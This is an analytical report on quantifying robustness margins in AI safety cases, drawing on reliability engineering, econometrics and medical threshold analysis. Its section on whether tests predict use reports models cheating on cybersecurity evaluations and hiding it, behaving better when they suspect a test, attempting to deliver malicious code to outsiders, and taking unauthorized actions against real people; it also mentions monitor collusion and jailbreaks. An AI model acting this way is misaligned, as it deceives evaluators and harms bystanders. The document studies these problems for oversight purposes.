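If two barriers each fail independently once in 1,000 times, they fail together once in a million times. Adding a common cause that disables both once in 100,000 times makes joint failure 11 times as likely. Improving either barrier separately then hardly helps, because most joint failures come from the common cause.

Software engineers once hoped to avoid this problem by having separate teams write the same program. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same hard places. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents using 23 models, and also found substantial overlap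 in the failures.

The failures of AI safeguards can overlap in the same way. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out, using 560 actions that they should have blocked. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of these actions together missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A judge combined with 174 fixed text-matching rules missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence, even though the rules alone missed 13.4%.

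Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers. By this measure, the two judges together count as about 1.3 layers, and the judge combined with the rules counts as about two. Every pair of judges in the main comparison overlapped significantly, even when the judges came from different companies, so using a second judge from another company doesn't guarantee independence. Yang could not tell how much of the overlap came from similarities between the judges and how much from actions that are hard for any judge to assess.

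This table uses the same measure to show roughly how overlap could affect the worked example. In every row, the model alone still fails on 25% of attempts and the filter alone on 20%.

| How the two safeguards fail | f | R | Joint margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.05 | 0.010 | 1.00 |
| A common cause defeats both on 5% of attempts | 0.08 | 0.016 | 0.70 |
| They are worth 1.3 layers, like Yang's two judges | 0.14 | 0.029 | 0.41 |
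| Together as often as possible | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.26 |

If the company has measured the two separate rates correctly, f cannot exceed 0.20, the lower of the two. The breaking point of f is 0.40, so no amount of overlap can overturn the conclusion unless another estimate is wrong as well.

Yang's figures come from a fixed collection of actions, with no attacker adapting to the safeguards. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and the rules missed 52.9% on one unfamiliar set of cases even without an attacker. An attacker would look for requests that every safeguard misses, so nearly independent failures in a fixed test don't show that the safeguards would fail independently under attack.

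Overlap also affects which safeguard is worth adding. When Yang added rules for cloud computing, the rule layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the judges were already catching everything the new rules caught. A crude blocklist missed 86% of the actions by itself but caught a few that three judges had let through.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a similar argument about methods for training safe models. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, and a catastrophe requires all ten to fail, the risk is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and one in ten if they always coincide. They compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many weaknesses. They therefore suggest that researchers should often favor a method with different weaknesses over a more reliable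 one with the same weaknesses. Their comparison is theoretical, so it can only suggest where methods are likely to fail together, not measure how often they do.

### When overlap helps

Overlap is not always harmful. Ben-Haim compares two systems made of the same two units. Each unit fails with an estimated probability of 0.01, and both fail together with an estimated probability of 0.0001. In a *parallel* system either unit is enough, so the system fails only if both do. In a *serial* system both units are essential, and the probability of failure is

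0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0199.

Ben-Haim lets each of the three probabilities be wrong by up to h. Here h is an absolute amount, not a fraction of the estimate, and the joint probability can never exceed the smaller of the two single ones. The worst case for the parallel system is a joint failure probability of 0.0001 + h, so its robustness is

ĥ = limit − 0.0001.

If the limit is 0.001, the robustness is 0.0009. An error of that size would change a single unit's failure probability by 9%, but it would make joint failure ten times as likely as the estimate. The safety of a redundant system therefore depends on a very small number that engineers can rarely measure directly.

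The worst case for the serial system is that failures never overlap, since it then breaks down as often as possible. Its robustness is (limit − 0.02)/2 for any limit of at least 0.0202.

A safety case usually contains both parallel and series structures. Safeguards are in parallel if harm requires all of them to fail. The claims in an argument are often in series, so the argument fails if any one of them does, as with the seven parts of the claim about taking a system offline within a week. An analyst who assumes that everything fails together is therefore cautious about the safeguards but optimistic about the claims.

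### The breakdown frontier

Econometricians have a way to show several possible errors at once. In *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers*, Masten and Poirier (2017) start from a conclusion and look for the weakest assumptions that would still support it. With two assumptions, these form a curve called the *breakdown frontier*. The conclusion holds for every combination of errors on one side of the curve, which they call the robust region. On the other side, the evidence no longer establishes whether the conclusion is true.

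Masten and Poirier apply this to the effect of having been a child soldier on later wages in Uganda. One assumption is that becoming a child soldier was as good as random. The other, *rank invariance*, is that a person's place in the wage ranking would be the same with or without that experience. They relax both assumptions by degrees, and for rank invariance they vary the share of people for whom it may fail. They find that sufficiently weak conclusions still hold under failures of both assumptions at once, while some stronger ones hold under failures of rank invariance but not necessarily of random assignment.

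In the worked example, let a be the factor by which the true u exceeds its estimate, and b the same for f. If N is at its nominal estimate, the frontier is

a × b = 8.

The conclusion only just holds if u is eight times its estimate and f is right, if u is four times its estimate and f is twice its estimate, or if both are about 2.83 times their estimates. The breaking points are the ends of this curve, where a or b equals one. An info-gap analysis with equal fractional errors gives the point where a and b are equal, while the full curve can be used without deciding which estimate is more uncertain. If N is also twice its estimate, the curve moves inward to a × b = 4.

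Masten and Poirier point out that the two axes need not have the same units, so the company can also plot overlap between the safeguards. Let w run from 0, when they fail independently, to 1, when their failures coincide as far as possible, with f rising in proportion from 0.05 to 0.20. The frontier is then

a = 8 / (1 + 3w).

The true u can be eight times its estimate if the safeguards are independent, 3.2 times if the overlap is halfway to its maximum, and twice if the overlap is complete. A reviewer who doubts that the safeguards are independent can see how much the margin for error in u shrinks as they overlap.

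Masten and Poirier also use the area of the robust region as a measure of robustness. This is less useful here because the area depends on the choice of scale. They estimate their frontier from survey data, so they add a confidence band. The company's frontier follows exactly from its formula and its limit, but it is accurate only if the formula is.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A risk estimate assumes that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make this explicit. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

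P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A report normally gives only P(X | A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose it puts the risk at 0.01%, there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and the risk is 5% if so. The overall risk is

0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006,

or 0.06%, six times the stated figure. More than four-fifths of this comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so refining the original estimate would barely change the total.

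Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into errors of theory, model and calculation. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, physicists expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Adjusting the model's parameters could not have revealed the missing reaction.

The correction matters most when the stated risk is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the LHC would cause a black-hole disaster. Even with a one-in-a-billion chance that the argument was flawed, and a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if it was, the overall risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, and the original figure would contribute practically nothing to it.

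The two extra probabilities are much harder to justify. For P(not A), Ord and colleagues use the retraction rate of medical papers, which would be between 0.1% and 1%, according to one statistical model, if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a lower bound because serious errors can go unnoticed. They also consider a safety analysis for an earlier collider that had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The safety case for that collider did contain a flaw, and the collider ran for five years before anyone noticed. Correcting the flaw left the estimated risk very low.

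These figures are a weak guide to AI safety cases, which are newer and rely more on judgment. METR's reviews of Anthropic often accepted the conclusion but faulted the argument. This suggests that the chance of a flawed argument may be well above 1%, but also that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so P(X | not A) may be low. Nobody has much evidence about how low it is. Ord and colleagues write about the LHC that "we really have very little idea" of this probability.

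Critics could object that if an argument is in doubt, the risk might just as easily be lower than stated. Ord and colleagues answer that if the stated risk is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. That answer is weaker for a company that already estimates a 1% risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends rough probabilities by arguing that when someone has to choose, and doing nothing is one of the options, there is no alternative to imprecise and contested estimates. This justifies using the formula to inform a decision, but not treating its output as a measurement.

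Ord and colleagues also use the formula in reverse to find what the unknown probabilities would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. The company can do the same with its chance of at least one added attack in a year, which is about 1% at the nominal estimates and 7.7% at the limit.

| Chance of an added attack if the argument is wrong | Highest acceptable chance that the argument is wrong |
|---|---|
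| 100% | 7% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 20% | 35% |
| 7.7% or less | Any |

This is another breakdown frontier. A reviewer only has to judge which side of it the company is on, without settling on exact values. The limit here is loose enough that a careful argument could support it. A limit of one in ten million per year, as in the chatbot sketch by Buhl and colleagues, is much harder to support. If the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, the risk when it is wrong would have to be below one in 100,000 per year.

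### Do tests predict use?

An argument can be wrong because a model behaves differently in tests than in use. Evidence from 2026 shows that this happens and that the errors can go in either direction.

Tests can understate what a model can do if they limit how much computing power it uses on each task. Evaluators usually set this limit in *tokens*, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that AI agents solved about 8% of AISI's narrower cybersecurity tasks only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. AISI also estimated the best models' *time horizon*, the length of task they have an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long it would take a skilled person. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older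 ones, so a limit that was adequate for one model may be too low for its successor.

AISI found that more computing power helped most when agents could check their own work, as in programming, and that results on a set of health questions soon stopped improving. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that a flat curve can be misleading, because the test may not have let the model use the extra computing power well.

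Successful cheating can cause the opposite error, making a model appear more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July, reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to get around the rules of its cybersecurity tests, for instance by searching the internet for solutions. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and knows of no successful cheating in its published capability results, but it expects detection to become harder as models improve. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning.

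Cheating can leave evaluators without a usable estimate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. (METR's horizons use a 50% chance of success, so they are not comparable with AISI's.) METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmarks and the general trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

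Another problem with testing how a model chooses to behave is that the model may realize what the test is for. In July, models in an AISI cybersecurity test took unauthorized actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In October, AISI (2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the actions caused no real-world harm. For the accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios that tempted them to attack outsiders.

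Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The company's later models did so in 1% or fewer, but they also recognized far more often that they might be in a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not confidently credit the drop to better alignment. A safety case that cited the lower rate would need separate evidence that the models behave as well when they don't suspect a test.

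A model that thinks its surroundings are fake can also look worse than it is, because it may do things it would not do to real people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its behavior hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take bad behavior in simulations seriously, because in the July incident Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated.

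They also found that a model's answers about an action can be a poor guide to what it will do. Most of the models they tested often continued an attack in situations where the models, when asked separately, said it would harm real people. A developer who tests a model's judgment with direct questions therefore learns little about how it will act during a long task.

These results come from cybersecurity exercises, and Järviniemi and colleagues don't know how far they apply elsewhere. The researchers also switched off safeguards against cyber misuse that ordinary users would encounter. Better tests may also be possible. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setup whose records none of the tested models could reliably tell apart from records of real use, but later models may be better at spotting the difference. For now, a developer needs evidence for each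 new model that test results predict its behavior in use.

### What a developer can grade

Some of these errors vary in size. A model may be somewhat or much more capable than the tests showed, and two safeguards may overlap a little or a lot. A developer can put such an error on an axis of a breakdown frontier and ask how large it could be before the conclusion fails.

For example, if the company measured u in a trial with a low token cap, the true u may be higher. The breaking point of u is eight times its estimate, and AISI's estimated time horizon grew sevenfold when the cap rose. A sevenfold longer horizon doesn't mean that u is seven times as large, but it shows that one choice in test design can change a measure of capability by nearly the whole margin. The company can reduce this doubt by repeating the trial with higher caps until the result levels off.

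Differences in a model's behavior are harder to grade. If a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, an analyst can ask what would happen if the true rate were ten times as high. But if it never misbehaves in tests, any multiple of the observed rate is still zero, so the analyst has to use an absolute error instead, such as a true rate of up to 5%. If the model recognized the tests, the analyst can't tell from them whether 5% is pessimistic enough.

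Other assumptions are all-or-nothing. A list of routes to harm either includes the one attackers use or leaves it out. A single counterexample can refute a general premise, as reviewers tried to do with DeepMind's premise about humans under normal oversight. In the worked example, the company's formula leaves out theft of the model, so the company would learn nothing about that risk by doubling or tripling N, u and f. The company has three ways to deal with an assumption like this.

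One is to give the missing route *a separate branch* of the argument. Let p be the chance that someone has stolen the model, and suppose that thieves would make ten further attempts a year with no safeguards to stop them. Then

R = 0.01 + p × 10 × 0.02 = 0.01 + 0.2p,

which stays within the limit as long as p is no more than 35%. If a stolen copy led to 100 attempts a year, p could be no more than 3.5%. Once somebody has thought of the route, the assumption that it doesn't exist becomes an estimate with a breaking point.

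To cover routes that nobody has thought of, a safety case needs a different kind of branch, a second argument for the same conclusion that doesn't depend on the first. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the LHC for doing this. Its physicists argued that any tiny black holes would decay at once. If that was wrong, known physics implied that the black holes would keep their electric charge, and the Earth's long exposure to cosmic rays would already have shown them to be harmless. If that was wrong too, the survival of very dense stars limited how fast a black hole could consume the Earth.

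A second argument can greatly reduce the overall risk if it fails independently of the first. In the earlier example, a stated risk of 0.01% became 0.06% because of a 1% chance that the argument was wrong. Suppose a second argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the stated risk is right if either argument is sound. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1%, and the overall risk is about 0.015%. If the second argument fails whenever the first does, the risk remains 0.06%. Two arguments that rely on tests the model can recognize would be close to this worse case.

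The company can also add *an independent safeguard* that works whichever route attackers take. Imagine a check on purchases of some material that the attack requires, which stops three-quarters of all attacks. Even if theft were certain and led to ten further attempts a year, R would be

(0.01 + 0.2) / 4 ≈ 0.05,

still within the limit. The company wouldn't need to know how the attackers had obtained the model's help. But the safeguard must not share a weakness with the others. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* recommends barriers that use different technologies, signals or power supplies. For an AI system, a second filter built on the same model would be a poor choice.

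If neither of these is possible, the company can state conditions under which its safety case applies. It could limit the case to models that nobody has stolen and to tasks that use no more tokens than its tests allowed, and commit to withdrawing the case if either condition fails. This is easy to do, but it helps only if the company can tell when a condition has failed. It can count tokens, but it may not detect a careful thief. It would be harder still to notice that a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, so a company that assumes its model behaves equally well outside tests needs a safeguard that works even if that assumption is false.

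## What should a safety case report about its assumptions?

For each key assumption, a safety case should report the best estimate, how wrong that estimate could be before the conclusion fails, how the developer would notice such an error, and what the developer would then do. No standard prescribes such a report. The format proposed here combines assurance practice, info-gap analysis, Sobol analysis, and two methods used in medical research.

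The nearest existing rule is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it commit to leaving a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for later improvements in the model, tests that miss some of its capabilities, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. The companies also tell the EU's AI Office how large the margin is and under what foreseeable conditions their justification "would no longer hold".

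However, the chapter lets companies express risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical". The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models, which the experts who led the drafting assumed to be about 5 to 15.

### The three approaches compared

| Approach | Question it answers | What it needs | What it cannot show | How it can mislead |
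|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance case practice | What reasons are there to doubt each claim, and has anyone answered them? | Written claims, evidence, and reviewers who look for defeaters | How far an estimate can be off before the conclusion fails | A thorough document reassures readers although nobody thought of the defeater that matters |
| Info-gap analysis | How large an error in all the estimates at once can the conclusion survive? | A risk model, a limit, nominal estimates and a scale for the errors | How likely such errors are, or what happens if the model has the wrong form | A favorable estimate or scale makes the margin look wide |
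| Sobol analysis | Which estimate contributes most to the uncertainty in the result? | A risk model and a probability distribution for every input | How close the risk is to the limit | A distribution that is too narrow makes an important input look minor |

A developer can use the three methods in sequence, starting with the search for defeaters, because only people can notice an assumption that the risk model leaves out. Sobol indices then help the developer decide which estimate to study further, and info-gap analysis gives the margin that remains after the study. A developer who cannot defend any probability distributions can skip the Sobol indices and still report margins.

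### A sample report

This is what the company in the worked example might publish. The evidence and the responses are as fictional as the company.

| Assumption | Nominal estimate and evidence | Breaking point | Range the evidence supports | Total Sobol index (target index) | What would reveal failure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N, serious misuse attempts per year | 10, from banned accounts and police records | 80 | 4 to 19 | 0.29 (0.65) | Seven or more attempts detected in a quarter | Check the identity of users who ask about the relevant topics |
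| u, increase in an attempt's chance of success | 0.02, from a trial with volunteers | 0.16 | 0.008 to 0.039 | 0.29 (0.65) | A repeat of the trial gives 0.04 or more | Block the kind of help that volunteers found most useful |
| f, share of attempts that evade the safeguards | 0.05, from 10 successes in 200 red-team attempts | 0.40 | 0.009 to 0.14 | 0.74 (0.94) | 20 or more successes in a monthly round of 200 attempts | Fix the weakness within a week or restrict access |

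The ranges are the middle 90% of the lognormal distributions used to compute the Sobol indices. With ten successes in 200 red-team attempts, statistical error alone would give f a range of roughly 3% to 8%, but the company uses a much wider range because real attackers may be better or worse than its red team.

Every range ends well short of the breaking point. But if all three quantities were at the top of their ranges, R would be

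19 × 0.039 × 0.14 ≈ 0.10,

which is over the limit of 0.08. The company therefore adds a statement of the joint margin. The conclusion holds if there are up to 20 attempts a year, up to 10% of them evade the safeguards, and each evasion adds up to four percentage points to the chance of success. The company can also report that the chance of exceeding the limit is about 0.7%, provided its distributions are right and the inputs are independent.

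Below the table, the company lists the assumptions that have no numerical margin, with what it does about each:

- Nobody has stolen the model. The company withdraws the safety case if it finds evidence of theft.
- The formula includes every important route to harm. An outside team looks for missing routes twice a year.
- Red-teamers and volunteers resemble real attackers. The company compares their methods with those in its logs of real attempts.
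- The model refuses as reliably in use as it does in tests. The company keeps a safeguard outside the model that works even if this is false.

Stelling and colleagues asked for something similar when they assessed a company's plan to rely on automated monitoring. They suggested that the company state, for example, whether it assumes that the model's written reasoning is faithful and that the model does not collude with its monitor. They also wanted evidence for such assumptions. An assumption can move from the list to the table once somebody finds a way to measure it. Theft, for example, could move if the company added a term for it to the formula.

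The last column of the table matters because companies plan more for preventing failures than for what to do when prevention fails. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that safety policies have clear internal triggers but reveal too little about how a company would act on a warning. It proposes a public registry of scenarios, where AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file "if-then" plans. Each plan would state its trigger, the organization's response and the resources set aside for it. A promise to fix a weakness within a week is more credible if the company also names the engineers who would do it.

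### Medical guidelines and threshold analysis

Medical guideline writers already calculate breaking points. *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis* (Caldwell, Ades and colleagues, 2016) examines how large a bias in the evidence would have to be to change a recommendation, and what the new recommendation would be. A network meta-analysis combines many trials to compare treatments, including some that no trial has compared directly.

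The usual alternative is GRADE, a system for rating the quality of evidence. *Threshold Analysis as an Alternative to GRADE for Assessing Confidence* (Phillippo, Dias and colleagues, 2019) argues that such ratings do not show how much the recommendation depends on a piece of evidence, and poor evidence is of little concern if the recommendation hardly depends on it.

One of their examples is a British guideline on social anxiety disorder, which drew on 100 studies of 41 treatments. The best estimates favored group cognitive behavioral therapy combined with the drug phenelzine. The studies directly compared 84 pairs of treatments. Only five of these comparisons could change the recommendation if they were off by less than 0.8 standard deviations, which is already a large effect. In all five cases, the new recommendation would have been cognitive therapy, which already ranked second.

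They also tested an error that many of the estimates might share. Patients know whether they are getting therapy, so studies may exaggerate the benefits of psychological treatments. The recommendation would change only if the exaggeration were at least 1.54 standard deviations, which would mean that most of the treatments were harmful.

A migraine guideline was much more fragile. Changing one comparison by 0.09 headache days a month, or about two hours, would have added another treatment to the recommended list. The GRADE ratings showed no relationship to the size of the thresholds, so reviewers could not have used them to find the evidence that mattered most.

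Other researchers have since used the method. *Using threshold analysis to assess the robustness of public health intervention recommendations* found a robust recommendation for preventing falls among young children at home, but not for preventing poisoning. *Digital and hybrid interventions for subacute and chronic low back pain* says Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends threshold analysis for complex networks. The method is therefore practical, and it can show that a recommendation isn't robust. These studies don't test whether it leads to better recommendations.

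AI developers could copy several habits from guideline analysts, who concentrate on assumptions where a plausible error would come close to changing the recommendation, even if other assumptions have weaker evidence. Guideline analysts also mark any direction in which no error could change the recommendation. In the worked example, the conclusion holds however far N, u and f fall below their estimates, so reviewers need to look only for reasons why the estimates might be too low. A developer can also test the combined effect of errors that share a cause. If the company recruited both its red-teamers and its volunteers from the same pool of amateurs, f and u may both be too low, so the company should test the two errors together.

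The thresholds in Phillippo and colleagues' method follow from the mathematics, but somebody still has to judge whether an error of that size is plausible. They report that guideline developers managed this in a live trial of the method. The guideline developers could draw on research into how much various flaws distort the results of clinical trials, whereas AI developers have much less evidence about how far red-team results differ from real attacks.

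### E-values, and what happens when a margin becomes routine

Epidemiologists use a single number, the *E-value*, for a similar purpose. People who receive a treatment often differ in other ways from those who do not, and an unmeasured difference, called a *confounder*, may explain why their health differs. The E-value measures how strongly a confounder would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result.

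*Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) introduces the method with a study of infant deaths from respiratory infection. Infants fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die as those exclusively breastfed. The study accounted for income and education but not smoking, and mothers who smoke may breastfeed less.

Let a be the ratio by which the confounder raises the risk of death, and b the ratio by which it is more common in one group than in the other. The most it can inflate the result is a factor of

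B = ab / (a + b − 1).

Setting a and b equal, and B equal to the observed risk ratio RR, gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

For a risk ratio of 3.9, the E-value is about 7.3. Smoking could explain the result away only if its risk ratios with the exposure and the outcome were both about 7.3, or if one were smaller and the other larger. The E-value therefore resembles a joint margin with equal errors. For a study linking breastfeeding to less childhood leukemia, the E-value was only 1.8, so a much weaker confounder could explain that result.

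VanderWeele and Ding recommend a second E-value, calculated from the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. For the infant deaths, the E-value falls from 7.3 to 3.0. A developer could likewise calculate a second margin from the pessimistic end of the evidence. With f at 14%, the top of its range, the joint margin in the worked example falls from 1 to about 0.42.

Margins in safety cases could end up being reported but having little effect on conclusions, as seems to have happened with E-values. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) examined 87 papers that reported 516 E-values. Only 19 papers compared the E-values with how strong confounders in that field were likely to be. The median E-value was 1.88 where researchers thought confounding probably affected their results and 1.82 where they thought it did not, so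 E-values seem to have had little influence on what researchers concluded. Blum and colleagues worry that easy-to-use E-value software may make researchers even less careful about confounding.

In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) accept much of this. They point out that 52 of 69 comparable papers without E-values did not discuss unmeasured confounding. They recommend that researchers name the likely confounders and compare the E-value with the strength of measured factors. For example, *Progression-free survival outcomes of PARP inhibitors in ovarian cancer*, a study of a class of cancer drugs, gives an E-value of about 3.5 and names doctors' prescribing preferences and patients' general fitness as factors that could still matter.

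A safety case should likewise list what could use up its margin, such as a published jailbreak that completely defeats the safeguards. The case breaks when f reaches eight times its estimate, and the company could also compare that factor with its own past errors. If red-team estimates for earlier models were too low by factors of two to four, readers would have some basis for judging the margin.

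### When does a margin expire?

A margin is accurate only for the time when the developer measured it. Suppose attackers improve so that f doubles every six months, while N and u stay the same. The risk then doubles every six months too. A factor of eight is three doublings, so the margin lasts 18 months. In general, a margin lasts

T × log₂(limit / R),

where T is the time in which the risk doubles.

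| Months since measurement | f | R | Joint margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 20% | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 18 | 40% | 0.08 | 0 |

The company should not plan to rely on its safety case for the full 18 months. If N also doubles every year, the margin lasts only 12 months. The company also needs time to respond. If confirming a problem takes two months and fixing it takes one, the company has to begin by month 15, when f is about 28%. If it wants to keep a joint margin of at least 0.5, its case expires after about seven and a half months.

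A sudden failure leaves less time. Suppose a jailbreak raises f to 100% overnight, and the company treats 0.08 as its allowance for the whole year. At ten attempts a year, R rises from 0.01 to 0.2, and the company uses up the allowance in about 4.4 months. This is similar to the three months in Clymer and colleagues' simulation. If news of the jailbreak also triples the number of attempts, the allowance lasts about six weeks.

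A *dynamic safety case* links an argument to measurements taken in use, so that a bad reading leads someone to revise the argument. These measurements are called *safety performance indicators*, and safety engineers can choose them by working from the defeaters. In the worked example, one defeater is that real attackers share the prompts that work, so a suitable indicator would be the number of working jailbreaks for the assistant on public forums.

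Some assumptions are easier to monitor than others. The sample report sets an alarm at 20 successes in 200 red-team attempts. If f is still 5%, the chance of a false alarm in any month is less than 0.3%. If f has risen to 10%, the alarm goes off in about half of months, and at 15% it goes off in almost all of them. This works well because the company can run as many attempts as it likes, but the test measures only what the company's red team can do.

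N is harder to monitor because attempts are rare. If they doubled to 20 a year, the alarm at seven attempts in a quarter would go off in only about one quarter out of four, even if the company detected every attempt. The company can learn about u only by repeating its trial. Watching for successful attacks would be almost useless for checking the safety case, because even if the risk were right at the limit, there would be a 92% chance of no added attack in a given year.

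The EU's safety chapter calls for monitoring after release, and suggests methods such as rewards for people who report flaws and searches of public forums. Companies commit to updating their reports when one of the listed conditions occurs, and at least every six months for their most capable models. But a company can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. In the worked example, f rises because attackers learn, not because the model changes, so the company could skip the routine update even as its margin shrank. It would still have to report once it had good reason to think its justification was seriously weakened. The company can close this gap by listing a value of f, such as 10%, among the conditions that trigger an update.

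### Could a developer game the report?

A developer can widen its margin by choosing low estimates. If it lowers each of the three by a fifth, N becomes 8, u becomes 0.016 and f becomes 0.04. The joint margin rises from 1 to 1.5, although the assistant is no safer. The values of N, u and f at which the conclusion fails stay the same, so reporting them along with the multiple makes it easier for readers to spot a low estimate.

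The company can also choose a favorable scale for the errors, which is the weakness that critics of info-gap analysis have stressed. One remedy is to commit to the formula, the limit and the scale before testing begins. Mengesha's registry, with standardized and time-stamped entries, could hold these commitments alongside the response plans. Committing in advance prevents a company from changing the scale after seeing disappointing results, but the company could still register a favorable one, perhaps after private tests. It also makes honest corrections more awkward.

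Outside reviewers can calculate the margin from their own estimates. For example, a reviewer who expects 20 attempts a year, an evasion rate of 8% and an increase of three percentage points would get an R of 0.048 and a joint margin of 0.19. Publishing 0.19 beside the company's figure of 1 would show how much depends on the disagreement. The EU's safety chapter gives this some support, because companies attach available reports from outside evaluators, who keep control over publishing their findings. Confidentiality can still limit what they publish. Reviewers also get much of their evidence from the company, and Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment show how little of that evidence may reach the public.

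In epidemiology, VanderWeele and Ding acknowledge the same complaint, that researchers will pick whatever values make a result look robust. They suggest a large table of values, or a plot of every combination that would overturn the result. The breakdown frontier shows these combinations for two of the company's assumptions at a time. With more assumptions the plot becomes hard to draw, as Phillippo and colleagues found with their thresholds. A full curve also protects readers only against a selective choice of points. It doesn't help if the company has left theft out of the formula, because every point on the curve is then wrong in the same way.

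None of these remedies helps if developers report a margin only when it is wide. VanderWeele and Mathur suspect that researchers do this with E-values. E-values calculated from confidence intervals seemed somewhat larger in Blum and colleagues' sample than in a study that computed them whether or not the original researchers had reported any. VanderWeele and Mathur expect selective reporting to continue until journals require some kind of sensitivity analysis. For AI, a regulator would have to impose that requirement.

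### How much robustness is enough?

Neither medical method has a general passing mark. VanderWeele and Mathur decline to set cut-offs for E-values because a large value in one field may be small in another. Phillippo and colleagues leave the decision to subject experts.

A developer could require a margin larger than any of its past errors. This is a sensible minimum, but it gives only weak assurance when the record is short. If the next error comes from the same distribution as nine past ones, it has a 10% chance of being larger than all of them. Lowering that chance to 1% would take 99 past errors, and no developer has released that many comparable frontier models. New models and new attackers also make it doubtful that future errors will resemble past ones.

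To raise its joint margin from 1 to 2, the company would have to cut its estimated risk from 0.01 to about 0.003, for example by lowering the evasion rate from 5% to 1.5%. Stricter safeguards would probably also refuse more legitimate requests. Calculating the margin cannot determine how much inconvenience to users is worth accepting for protection against an error that may not exist.

The choice of margin is also partly a choice of limit. In the worked example, requiring a joint margin of m is the same as requiring

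R ≤ limit / (1 + m)³

at the nominal estimates. A regulator who set a limit of 0.08 and demanded a joint margin of 1 would in effect be allowing an estimated risk of 0.01. The exponent is three because the argument multiplies three uncertain estimates. With five, the same margin would reduce the allowed estimate to 0.0025, so the rule is stricter for a developer whose argument multiplies more guesses. A regulator that sets the limit should therefore set the required margin with it. If the developer chooses the margin, it is also choosing how strict the limit will be in practice.
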